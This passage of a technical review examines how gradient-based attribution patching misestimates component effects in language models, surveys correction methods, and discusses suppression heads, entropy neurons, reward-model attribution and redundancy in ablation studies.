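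The researchers developed GradDrop to catch such components. It runs the backward pass once per layer, blocking gradients through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates with a small rescaling. If the −9.5 runs through a single layer of a ten-layer model, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, and the final score is about 1.1. This is twice the true effect, but large enough that someone would check the component. Because GradDrop averages absolute values, its score does not show which direction the output will move.

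Among the Pythia-12B neurons for which GradDrop helped most, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. A third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects.

These failures affected a small minority of components. Attribution patching found the largest effects with less computation than any alternative tested, even when the researchers paired two unrelated pieces of text. But the study only assessed rankings by magnitude and did not test how close the estimated sizes were to the true ones.

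### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang measured the sizes in models from five families, ranging from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-9B, on three kinds of task: indirect object identification, factual recall, and "Greater-Than", where the model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should choose a later year. For the first task they swapped names between prompts, and for the other two they replaced one token with a random one. They used the log-probability of the correct token as the output.

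The main error measure is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects across all heads. Over 14 combinations of model and task, this error ran from 7.4% to 68.7%. It varied considerably by task, at 15 to 22% for indirect objects, 7 to 44% for Greater-Than, and 42 to 69% for factual recall.

The typical error was much smaller for heads, because most heads are not among the top five. It also depended on the kind of component:

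| Component | Median relative error, gradient | Median relative error, with curvature term |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| MLP neurons, after the nonlinear function | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| MLP neurons, before the nonlinear function | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Whole MLP layer (one model) | 46% | 16% |
| Residual stream | 42–45% | 14% |

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how later layers respond, not from curvature at the component itself. Across three model families, the curvature of the full output was 2 to 66 times the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, and the correlation between them was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature alone produced errors above 750%.

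The conclusion holds for attention heads, since a head's output has no nonlinear function of its own left to pass through. The table suggests that it doesn't hold for MLP neurons. Patching a neuron just before its nonlinear function has the same true effect as patching it just after, because the function's output follows from its input, and the later layers are the same in both cases. Yet the error is about 35% before the function and 5% after it, so the local function must account for most of the larger error. The failed local correction doesn't contradict this, because it used the activation function's curvature without multiplying by the effect of the neuron's output on the model's output. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by scoring neurons after the nonlinear function, as *AtP* does.

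Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small shows how a single error can change a ranking. The head detects repeated names and belongs to the known circuit for indirect objects. By true effect it ranks 7th of 144, with a score of 0.765. Attribution patching gets the sign right but estimates the effect at only 0.174, which ranks the head 27th, so a researcher checking only the top 20 would miss it. Adding the curvature term raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

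Gradient estimates were far more accurate for sparse autoencoder features in the same model. Zhang and Wang patched about 2,500 features in each of two layers on the indirect object task, and the estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.9996 or higher. One feature usually makes up a small part of the residual stream, so patching it is close to the small change that the method assumes. The result covers one small model and one task, and it does not hold everywhere. Guo and colleagues found lower correlations when they ablated features in Gemma.

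### Flagging unreliable estimates

The reliability score is meant to identify bad estimates without patching. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 measurements of attention heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50%. Flagging components with R > 0.3 caught 89% of the bad estimates, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad.

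Those figures imply that about one estimate in six was bad overall, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. An unflagged estimate is therefore probably good, while a flag is mainly a reason to measure the true effect. Many of the false alarms probably concern components with tiny effects. When Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest true effects, the score separated good estimates from bad ones almost perfectly in every model tested. The share of flagged components also varies with the sample, and in another experiment on Pythia-410M the same threshold flagged only 7%.

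Computing R requires the curvature term, so anyone who has R also has the one-step correction. The flag is more useful for deciding where to use a more compute-intensive correction or a real patch.

### Following the curve

Adding the curvature term helped in 13 of the 14 combinations. On Greater-Than in Gemma-2-2B, it cut the top-five error from 7.4% to 0.6%. But on indirect objects in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, because the changes in activation were so large that the remainder exceeded the curvature term.

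The attention curve from earlier shows how this happens. When the score rises from 2 to 8, the weight rises by 0.12, but the gradient predicts a rise of 0.63. Adding the correction changes the prediction to −0.81, because it treats the curve's downward bend at s = 2 as constant, when the curve actually flattens out. The corrected estimate therefore has the wrong sign, whereas the gradient estimate was only too large.

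Zhang and Wang's solution is to divide the change into K equal steps, recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each, and add up the results. This reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². In the attention example, five steps give +0.10. In Pythia-410M, five steps reduced the error to 18.0%, slightly better than the uncorrected estimate.

Integrated gradients, an older method, also follows the path but uses only slopes. It averages the gradient at several points between the two activations and multiplies the average by the change. In the quadratic example, the version in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) would take slopes at a = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Their average is 0.7, so the predicted change is −0.7, which has the right sign and is close to the true −1, and using more points brings it closer.

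With equal compute, integrated gradients and the multi-step correction were about equally accurate. Seven of nine comparisons were statistical ties, and the multi-step correction was more accurate in the other two. Integrated gradients is compute-intensive because each component needs its own path. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so using ten points per head requires 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days for one task.

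They report that the curvature correction avoids this computation by handling all components in one batch. But this multiplies the Hessian by the changes in every component at once, so the result for any one head includes interaction terms that patching that head alone would not produce. An exact correction for isolated effects needs a separate calculation for each component.

Some errors barely shrink under any correction, even though both path methods should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the multi-step method left an error of 40.7% and integrated gradients left 40.6%, down from 51.7%. On indirect objects in Pythia-410M, going from 10 to 35 points raised the error of integrated gradients from 17.3% to 18.5%. When two different methods converge on the same wrong value, curvature is unlikely to be the cause. The methods may estimate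 something different from what the researchers measured, in which case the highest errors are partly due to that mismatch and not to a failure of gradients.

### Changing the backward pass

Other methods use about as much compute as attribution patching but change how gradients pass through the model. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for tracing a prediction back to its inputs. The backward pass treats the normalisation divisor and the attention weights as constants. For activation functions of the form x · Φ(x), such as GELU, it also holds Φ(x) constant. Where the model multiplies two varying quantities, it halves the gradient.

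For an activation function, this replaces the slope of the curve with the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point. The same rule can be applied to the quadratic example by writing it as a · (4 − 3a) and holding the bracket at its current value of 1. Moving a from 1 to 0 then gives the correct change of −1. But the rule is exact only for moves to zero. If a moves from 1 to 0.5, the true change is +0.25, but the rule predicts −0.5. The gradient predicts +1, which is too large but has the right sign.

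On 100 pairs of indirect object prompts, the rules improved agreement with activation patching across eight models. The largest gain was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Gains were also large for the residual stream but smaller for attention outputs. Correlation ignores any constant scaling error, so these results are better evidence for the relative sizes of the scores than for their absolute values. In a separate test on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, feature circuits chosen with these rules preserved about as much of the model's performance as circuits chosen with ten-point integrated gradients.

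*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduced GIM to address a different problem with the softmax. Attention weights must sum to one, so weight taken from one position goes to the others. If the other positions carry similar information, the head's output hardly changes, and the gradient for an influential attention score can vanish. This is one of several ways duplicates hide a component's importance. GIM adjusts the softmax gradient with a temperature, freezes normalisation, and normalises gradients.

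GIM's results depend on the measure. In Zhang and Wang's comparison on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the median error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. On their top-five measure, however, it did worse than plain attribution patching in nearly every combination. For indirect objects in GPT-2, the error rose from 18% to 55%. GIM was designed to find circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour, and Zhang and Wang accept that it may still be good for that. Its scores should not be used to predict the effect of patching one head.

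Arora and colleagues learn a ranking directly instead of estimating individual effects. Their method repeatedly picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, replaces the others with values from the contrasting prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. It leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard test of circuit discovery, scoring 5.6 where the next-best method scores 1.95. A circuit that matched the full model's logit difference at every size would score about 1. Scores far above 1 mean that the selected components produce a larger logit difference in favour of the correct answer than the whole model does, presumably because the ranking leaves out components that reduce it. A method can therefore score well on this benchmark and still predict the effects of single components poorly.

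### Learning from a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues observed that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, therefore patches a small sample of components with high, middling and low estimates and calculates the median error. It adds this median to the estimates for all unpatched components, then uses the rest of its budget to patch the components with the largest estimates.

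With 256 exact measurements per layer, this reduced the average error for MLP neurons by 17 to 26% in Gemma-2-9B and 14 to 18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When the researchers instead used the median error of the components with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on indirect objects in Gemma.

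Adding the same number to every unchecked estimate cannot change their order from most positive to most negative, but it can correct their sizes and the signs of those near zero. This fits the finding that both approaches already recovered the ten largest effects almost perfectly.

Guided-AP can also estimate each component's usual error from earlier prompts and use it to correct average effects on new ones. This cut the error of the averages by 75 to 79% on factual recall in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but raised it by 52% on indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. The corrections came from prompts on which a component's estimate was unusually high, and errors on those prompts may differ from errors elsewhere. Even where the correction works, the researchers project that it takes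 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much work as the initial measurements require.

The remedies differ mainly in which error they address and how their costs grow:

| Method | Error it addresses | Cost beyond attribution patching | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact softmax for queries and keys | Saturated attention | Less than two forward passes | Later layers remain linear |
| GradDrop | Cancelling routes | One backward pass per layer | Loses the sign |
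| One-step curvature correction | Leading error term | About three times the running time | Overshoots on large changes |
| Multi-step correction | Curvature along the path | Two backward passes per step | Grows with the number of steps |
| Integrated gradients | Curvature along the path | One backward pass per point, for each component | Impractical for all heads in large models |
| RelP | Misleading slopes in normalisation and MLPs | None | Needs rules for each architecture; smaller gains for attention |
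| GIM | Vanishing softmax gradients | None | Often worsens estimates for the most important heads |
| Guided-AP | Errors shared across components or prompts | A few hundred patches per layer, or earlier calibration prompts | Learned errors may not transfer |

When there are only a few components, patching each one is simpler than any of these corrections and gives the exact effect of that intervention. The corrections are useful when there are too many components to patch individually.

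### Putting a limit on what the ranking missed

None of the corrections guarantees that an important component hasn't been left off the list. *AtP* offers a statistical check that does not rely on gradients to measure the missing effects:

1. Set aside the components with the highest estimates, for example the top 1,024.
2. Choose a random subset of all components, patch the whole subset at once, and record the change in output. Repeat many times.
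3. For each component, compare the average change when the subset included it with the average when it did not. The difference estimates that component's own effect.
4. For each component outside the top group, test the hypothesis that its effect is at least some size θ. The smallest θ that the data reject for all of them is an upper limit on any missed effect, at the chosen confidence level.

Every run provides information about every component, so the number of runs need not grow in proportion to the number of components. The researchers illustrate two cases. In one, a large effect was missing from the top 1,024, and the limit settled near that effect's true size fairly early. In the other, no large effect was missing, and the limit kept falling as the number of runs increased.

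The check assumes that the effect of patching a subset is roughly the sum of the individual effects. This assumption calls for caution, because when Guo and colleagues ablated ten features at once, the summed predictions had the wrong sign. When the researchers apply the check to many prompts, it bounds only the average effect, so it can miss a component that has a large effect on one prompt and none on the rest.

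## Suppression, and why direct and total effects differ in sign

Gradient estimates go wrong mainly because the output is nonlinear. Direct contribution can have the wrong sign even when the output is linear, because it leaves out the indirect effect. If a component with a positive score also activates something that lowers the output by more than the component directly raises it, removing the component raises the output.

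The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The direct effect is measured with every later component held at its original value, and the indirect effect is what those components add when they change in response.

Suppose a network has a component A and a suppressor S = ReLU(2A), and its output is A − S. (ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.) When A = 1, S is 2 and the output is −1.

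| Intervention | A | S | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | −1 | |
| Remove A, hold S fixed | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 (direct effect) |
| Remove A, let S respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 (total effect) |
| Remove S | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

Removing A raises the output by 1, even though A's direct contribution is +1. The removal lowers the output by 1 directly and raises it by 2 indirectly.

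A gradient through the whole network predicts the correct sign. The slope is 1 along the direct route and −2 through S, for a total of −1. Multiplying this by the change in A, also −1, gives the correct prediction of +1. The sign error therefore comes from counting only the direct route.

More generally, if S = ReLU(kA) and A is positive, the slope is 1 − k. A suppressor with k between 0 and 1 shrinks A's effect, one with k = 1 cancels it, and one with k above 1 reverses it.

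The gradient also gives the wrong sign if the suppressor is inactive at the starting point. At A = −1, S is 0, the output is −1 and the slope is +1, so the gradient predicts that steering A up by 4 will raise the output by 4. But at A = 3 the suppressor reaches 6, and the output falls by 2, to −3.

In real models, cancellation on this scale seems to be unusual. *AtP* compared direct and total effects in Pythia-12B, and the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77 among components with any direct effect. For the neuron with a ratio of 12.2, the indirect effect must have cancelled either 92% or 108% of the direct effect. The total effect would have the opposite sign to the direct effect if the figure were 108%, but both figures give the same ratio because it compares only magnitudes.

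### Where studies draw the line

Papers define direct effects differently. When Wang and colleagues patched the direct paths from attention heads to the output, they froze the other heads but let the MLP layers respond, so their direct effects include some routes through MLPs. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, subtracted a component from the final residual stream and recomputed only the last normalisation, whereas direct logit attribution keeps that normalisation fixed too.

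| Measure | Frozen | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | All later layers and the normalisation divisor | Nothing |
| Direct effect, Baroni and colleagues | All later layers | Final normalisation |
| Direct path patching, Wang and colleagues | Other attention heads | MLP layers and final normalisation |
| Total effect | Nothing | Everything after the component |

How normalisation is handled matters even for the last step, from a head's output to the logits. Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with their own measure of direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average direct effect (95% confidence interval 30 to 66%). It was zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without normalisation. They measured only the correct token's logit. Because normalisation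 rescales all the logits together, the error for a difference between two logits could be larger or smaller.

Removing normalisation did not significantly improve attribution patching, although many researchers had expected it to. Normalisation is therefore probably not the main source of gradient errors, at least in these models.

### Attention heads that write against the answer

The best-known suppressors are heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues call negative name movers. In the indirect object task, the ordinary name movers attend to the correct name and raise its logit. The negative name movers also attend to names but lower those names' logits.

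To check that this holds for names in general, the researchers simulated each head attending to a single name and converted its output to logits. For all three ordinary name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they first flipped the sign of the output, and the name was then in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

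Direct contribution gives the right sign for the negative heads but works less well for the components that activate them. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that the name movers control the negative heads in this task. A name mover therefore resembles A in the toy network: it raises the correct name directly, which activates heads that lower it. Removing the name mover also removes some of this suppression, which is one form of self-repair. The suppression is too weak to change the model's top prediction, so here it reduces the name movers' net effect without reversing it.

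A proposed circuit can match a model's output while leaving out the model's suppressors. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads missed the full model's logit difference of 3.56 by 0.46. A simpler circuit missed it by only 0.1, even though it left out the negative heads and the backup heads that take over when name movers fail. The researchers exposed these omissions by removing the same groups of heads from the simpler circuit and the model, after which the model performed much better than the circuit.

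### What copy suppression does

McDougall and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, head 10.7 lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers predict if that token has already appeared in the text. It does this by attending to the earlier occurrence. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love". The head attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable.

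The sign of the head's effect therefore depends on which output a researcher measures. Suppose "love" and "war" are the only candidates, with logits of 2 and 1, so the probability of "war" is 0.27. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 2, the probability of "war" rises to 0.73, even though the head doesn't change the logit of "war". In the indirect object task, the correct answer is a name from earlier in the sentence, so the same mechanism lowers its logit.

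Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights:

- To test what the head detects, the researchers used each token's unembedding vector to stand for a confident prediction of that token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head's attention scores were highest for the same token in the text.
- To test what it writes, they simulated the head attending to one token at a time. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most. On real text, the same was true in 78.2% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token.

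They then measured how much of the head's behaviour this account explains. They kept the head's output from only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered each token's own logit. They replaced the output from the other tokens with averages. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 23.1% of the divergence when they ablated the head's entire direct effect, so they conclude that copy suppression explains 76.9% of what the head does.

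That percentage can make the account look more complete than it is. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits, so the unexplained 23.1% corresponds to an error about half the size of the head's effect (√0.231 ≈ 0.48). The percentage also covers only the direct path to the output, although McDougall and colleagues found that most of the head's effect on the loss takes that path. The account does not predict exactly when the head will be active or how strongly.

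Copy suppression occurs in more than one task and model. On sequences of random repeated tokens, head 10.7 also suppressed the token that would continue the repetition, more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small. A search of GPT-2 Medium for the same attention pattern found two of the three heads that counted most against the correct name in that model. Pythia models also have copy suppression, but it is weaker.

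### Suppressors in a chat model and an image generator

Suppression can also follow from an instruction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, told Llama-2 chat models to complete a factual statement truthfully without using a certain word. Forbidding the correct answer made the odds of the model giving it on average more than 1,000 times lower than forbidding a wrong answer did.

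The researchers split the final residual stream of the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 parts: the starting embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. They started from a prompt that forbade a wrong answer, replaced one part with its value from a prompt that forbade the right one, and recorded the change in the log-odds of the right answer. Because they made the replacement at the end of the model, they measured only direct effects, which exclude any effect a head has by activating other suppressors.

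Replacing the top 35 parts lowered the correct answer as much as replacing all 1,057. Together, the other 1,022 had roughly no net effect, but some of them pushed the correct answer back up, including head 29.19, which ranked near the bottom of the list.

The suppressors varied a great deal. The highest-ranked, head 18.9, gave 57% of its attention to the forbidden word, while head 31.27, also in the top 35, gave it 0.04%. Head 19.13 attended to the word more than head 31.27 did and had more suppressive weights, but it was not in the top 35. Neither attention patterns nor weights would have been enough to identify the important heads.

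These heads can also suppress a word that isn't forbidden. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the model completed "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" with "California" 96.3% of the time. Adding "from California" to the prompt's description of the assistant reduced this to 17.7%. Restoring only the top suppressor head to its value on the original prompt raised it to 37.3%, which is good evidence that the head caused part of the drop.

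In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) looked for suppression among features instead of heads. They trained transcoders on FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator that processes the text prompt and the developing image in separate streams. In the attribution graph of a cat feature in the image stream, they found a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and has many negative connections. They suspected that this text feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs.

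To test this, they multiplied feature activations by negative numbers while the model generated 36 images per condition. Annotators labelled the images without knowing which intervention had produced them.

| Prompt | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat features × −60 | Cat disappears in 88.9% of images |
| Dog | Suppressor × −60 | No cat appears in any image |
| Dog | Dog features × −60 | Dog disappears in 29 of 36 images, but a cat appears in only one |
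| Dog | Dog features × −20 and suppressor × −30 | Cat appears in 36.1% of images |

The suppressor had no visible effect by itself but apparently a large one in combination with other features, so an audit that altered one feature at a time would have missed it.

However, as Mazur and colleagues acknowledge, the joint intervention used a weaker multiplier on the dog features than the dog-only condition did, so the difference in strength could account for some of the result. The negative multipliers also reverse the suppression instead of only removing it. If a suppressor normally contributes −1 to a cat feature, setting it to zero raises the feature by 1, but multiplying it by −30 turns the contribution into +30, a rise of 31. The experiment supports the claim that the connection is negative, but establishing that the suppressor's normal activity keeps cats out of the images would require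 setting the suppressor to zero.

### Why a model might learn suppression

One part of a model may lower a prediction that another part raises. A likely reason is that the training loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With two possible tokens, a 99% prediction has a loss of 0.01 if it is right and 4.61 if it is wrong. For a 90% prediction, the losses are 0.11 and 2.30. The 90% prediction has the lower average loss whenever the model is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

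Wang and colleagues speculated that negative name movers help GPT-2 small hedge in this way. McDougall and colleagues later found some support for the idea. Most heads make the model's predictions more concentrated, but head 10.7 spreads them out more than any other, and by their measure it reduces overconfidence. They also report that removing its direct effect makes the model underconfident, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

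Better calibration could be a side effect. McDougall and colleagues suggest that early heads learn to copy words because words tend to recur, and that later heads learn to correct the cases where copying is wrong. Another possibility is that suppression offsets a bias in models like GPT-2, which use the same matrix to encode tokens and to produce logits. Sharing the matrix biases these models toward predicting the current token again. That can't be the whole explanation, since negative heads also appear in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. None of these theories has decisive evidence.

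Whole layers can play a similar role. *The Hydra Effect* describes late MLP layers that lower the score of the most likely token. These layers appear even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so models apparently don't need dropout to learn this kind of suppression.

### Neurons that act through normalisation

A neuron can also make a model less confident without directly lowering any particular token's logit. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by its spread, so increasing the spread shrinks every logit. Suppose the two leading logits are 6 and 3, and a neuron writes a large vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero, so its direct contribution to both logits is zero. If this vector doubles the divisor, the logits become 3 and 1.5, and the leading token goes from being 20 times as probable as the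 other to 4.5 times as probable.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons like this in the last layer of models from GPT-2 small to LLaMA2 7B. They call them entropy neurons because their main effect is to change how spread out the predictions are. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to nearly zero, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions.

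The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens. They did this once with the divisor free to respond, which gives the total effect, and once with the divisor frozen, which gives the direct effect. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was substantially larger, and in some cases the direct effect was a small fraction of it. Because these are averages of absolute changes, they show that the effects differ in size but not whether they differ in sign.

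The sign of the total effect varies from token to token. Neuron 2378 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is right and greatly reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. The neuron matters most in repeated text, where the model can predict the next word with high confidence. Researchers repeated 100-token passages once and, during the repetition, capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first occurrence. This reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, by up to 70%.

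An ordinary gradient includes the path through the divisor, so attribution patching can detect these neurons. RelP and attribution graphs like those of Mazur and colleagues would miss them, because both freeze the divisor. Baroni and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by showing that these neurons are inactive in GPT-2 models without normalisation.

Calibration can also produce an unexpected sign without acting through the divisor. Stolfo and colleagues describe a neuron in Pythia-410M that moves the model's predictions towards the overall frequencies of tokens in text. Because the model on average already predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, the neuron suppresses them, although one would expect it to promote them.

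### Direct contribution and patching in reward models

A striking disagreement between direct contribution and patching comes from *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score for the response's quality, which developers use to train chat models. It has one vector in place of an unembedding matrix, so a component's direct contribution is the dot product of its output with that vector.

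Nadaf studied two reward models with 8 billion parameters, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each has 32 layers, or 64 components if attention and MLP are counted separately. Across about 695 pairs of preferred and rejected responses per model, the largest direct contributions came overwhelmingly from the end of the network. For helpfulness, safety and correctness, the last MLP was among the top ten components in at least 192 of the 200 pairs for each model.

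For the causal test, Nadaf ran the model on the preferred response, replaced one component's activations with those from the rejected response, and measured the change in reward. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of each component's direct contribution and the size of its patching effect, across the 64 components.

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (p = 0.0002) | −0.282 (p = 0.024) |
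| Correctness | −0.255 (p = 0.042) | +0.125 (p = 0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (p = 0.598) | +0.075 (p = 0.556) |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the helpfulness pair, the largest direct contributions in Skywork came from the last three MLPs, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs, at 30.31 and 11.53, and the first attention layer, at 6.09, while the late MLPs had almost no patching effect. On the correctness pair, attention layers in the middle of the network had the largest patching effects.

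Nadaf concludes that linear attribution does not predict causal importance. The evidence for this is much weaker than the 695 pairs suggest, because the patching experiment used only one pair per category. Each p-value describes the pattern across the 64 components for a single pair, so it does not show whether the pattern holds for other pairs. The results are also sensitive to extreme components. For ArmoRM on correctness, the ordinary correlation was +0.42, but the rank correlation was +0.125. Nadaf acknowledges the single-pair limitation and treats the individual figures as point estimates.

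The correlations also don't show whether the signs agree, because Nadaf took absolute values before computing them. If every predicted effect had the right size but the wrong sign, the rank correlation would still be 1. A negative correlation means that components with large direct contributions tended to have small patching effects, whichever way the reward moved.

Some disagreement is inevitable because direct contribution and total effect measure different things. Suppose a network computes B = A and outputs 10B. A contributes nothing directly, but removing it changes the output as much as removing B does. Early layers in a real model are like A because everything after them depends on what they write. They can have large total effects and small direct contributions without any suppression.

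The near-zero effects of the late MLPs are harder to explain. Nadaf attributes them to redundancy, with parallel paths compensating for the missing component. That can't be right for the last MLP, because only the final normalisation and the reward vector come after it, so nothing is left to compensate.

A more likely explanation is that the two measures cover different token positions. The reward depends only on the residual stream at the final token, which is where Nadaf computed the direct contributions. The patching code copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter sequence. If the preferred response is longer, its final token is not patched. Patching the last MLP then cannot change the reward, and patching the MLP before it can do so only through the last attention layer. An early patch can reach the final token through many more layers. For such a pair,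 the procedure alone would produce large effects in early layers and tiny ones in late layers.

The early effects also look too large to reflect the preference between the two responses. On helpfulness pairs, Skywork's rewards for the preferred and rejected responses differed by 6.4 on average, but patching the first MLP moved the reward by 30.31. The responses contain different words at the same positions, so this patch combines the embedding of one word with the first MLP's output for another. Much of the effect may come from giving the model an input that makes no sense.

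The study is still a good reason not to use direct contribution in place of patching, but it does not test gradient attribution. A fairer comparison would patch the final token and keep the signs. It would compare direct contribution with a patch of the direct path, and gradient attribution with a patch that recomputes everything downstream. Nadaf reports that a full set of patches takes about 30 minutes per pair, so 20 pairs in each of the three categories would take about 30 hours per model.

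## Redundancy and self-repair after an ablation

A model can rely on a component and still give almost the same output without it. One possible reason is redundancy, where another component already makes the same contribution before the ablation. Another is self-repair, where later components change their outputs after the ablation and compensate for part of the lost contribution. Either can make an important component look unimportant when a researcher ablates it alone. Redundancy and self-repair require different follow-up experiments and affect gradient attribution differently.

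### Redundant and interdependent features

Suppose two features, A and B, both equal 1, and the output is y = A + B − AB, a smooth version of logical OR. The slope with respect to A is 1 − B = 0, so the gradient correctly predicts that removing A alone will not change the output. The same holds for B. But removing both features lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Now suppose y = AB, a version of logical AND, with A = B = 1. Each slope is 1, and removing either feature lowers the output by 1, as the gradient predicts. But the two predictions add up to a loss of 2, while removing both features lowers the output by only 1.

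| | y = A + B − AB | y = AB |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient prediction for removing A | 0 | −1 |
| Remove A | 0 | −1 |
| Remove A and B together | −1 | −1 |
| Remove both, then restore A | +1 | 0 |

Joint ablation reveals redundancy when removing both features does more damage than the two single ablations combined. When it does less, each feature depends on the other. Restoring either feature alone brings back the output in the OR network but not in the AND network. A researcher who only removes single features will miss both features in the OR network, and one who only restores single features will miss both in the AND network.

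Integrated gradients can spread credit over redundant features, but it then gives the same scores for the OR and AND networks. If A and B rise together from 0 to 1, the slope with respect to A falls from 1 to 0 in the OR network and rises from 0 to 1 in the AND network. Both slopes average one half, so each feature gets half the credit in both networks. If A moves alone while B stays at 1, A scores 0 in the OR network and 1 in the AND network, which matches the single ablations. A published integrated gradients score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which activations moved together.

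The double counting in the AND network also occurs in attention. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* gives an example in which an activation x = 3 feeds both a query, 4x = 12, and a key, 5x = 15. Their product is an attention score of 180. Setting x to zero lowers the score by 180, but the gradient predicts a fall of 360 because it counts the full product through both the query and the key. This error would not occur for a component that feeds only the query.

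Redundancy is harder to deal with than double counting, because the gradient and the single ablation agree. Suppose the OR network has a third feature C, also equal to 1, that has no influence on the output. B and C then have the same activation, and both have zero gradient and zero ablation effect. The difference between them shows only if A is removed first. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always separate a backup from an irrelevant component. Testing every pair is impractical at scale, since 300,000 candidate features form about 45 billion pairs.

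### Several features for one concept

Sparse autoencoders can split one concept across several features, creating redundancy among them. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) gave this as a reason not to use ablation. They studied the autoencoder features that are active when Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google chat model, answers as its default assistant, plays a persona such as a janitor or a dog, or writes a story. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to, so they steered with each feature in both directions instead.

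Danilov and colleagues' first explanation was feature splitting. Earlier measurements on other autoencoders found an average of about 1.5 to 3 features per concept, and they assumed 2.5 for theirs. The effect of splitting on an ablation depends on how the concept is divided among the features. If each feature covers different prompts, any one of them is active on about 40% of the relevant prompts. Ablating it should then have a full effect on those prompts and none on the rest, so the effect is small on average but easy to see on the prompts where the feature is active.

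If a behaviour is split across several features that are active on the same prompts, ablating one of them can have no effect on any prompt, which makes that feature look unimportant. Suppose three features contribute 1 each, and the behaviour appears whenever the total is above 1.5. Removing any one of them leaves a total of 2, so the behaviour still appears. It stops only when at least two are removed.

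Their second explanation was that the model can read the same information from more than one token. A chat prompt has several tokens between the user's message and the reply, and each can encode that the model is playing a dog. If a researcher removes the feature at one of these positions, later layers can recover the information from another. Removing a feature early also gives the model more layers in which to rebuild it. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports that erasing a signal at depths 3 to 8 had almost no lasting effect on the output, while erasing it at depths 20 and 25 had a clear effect.

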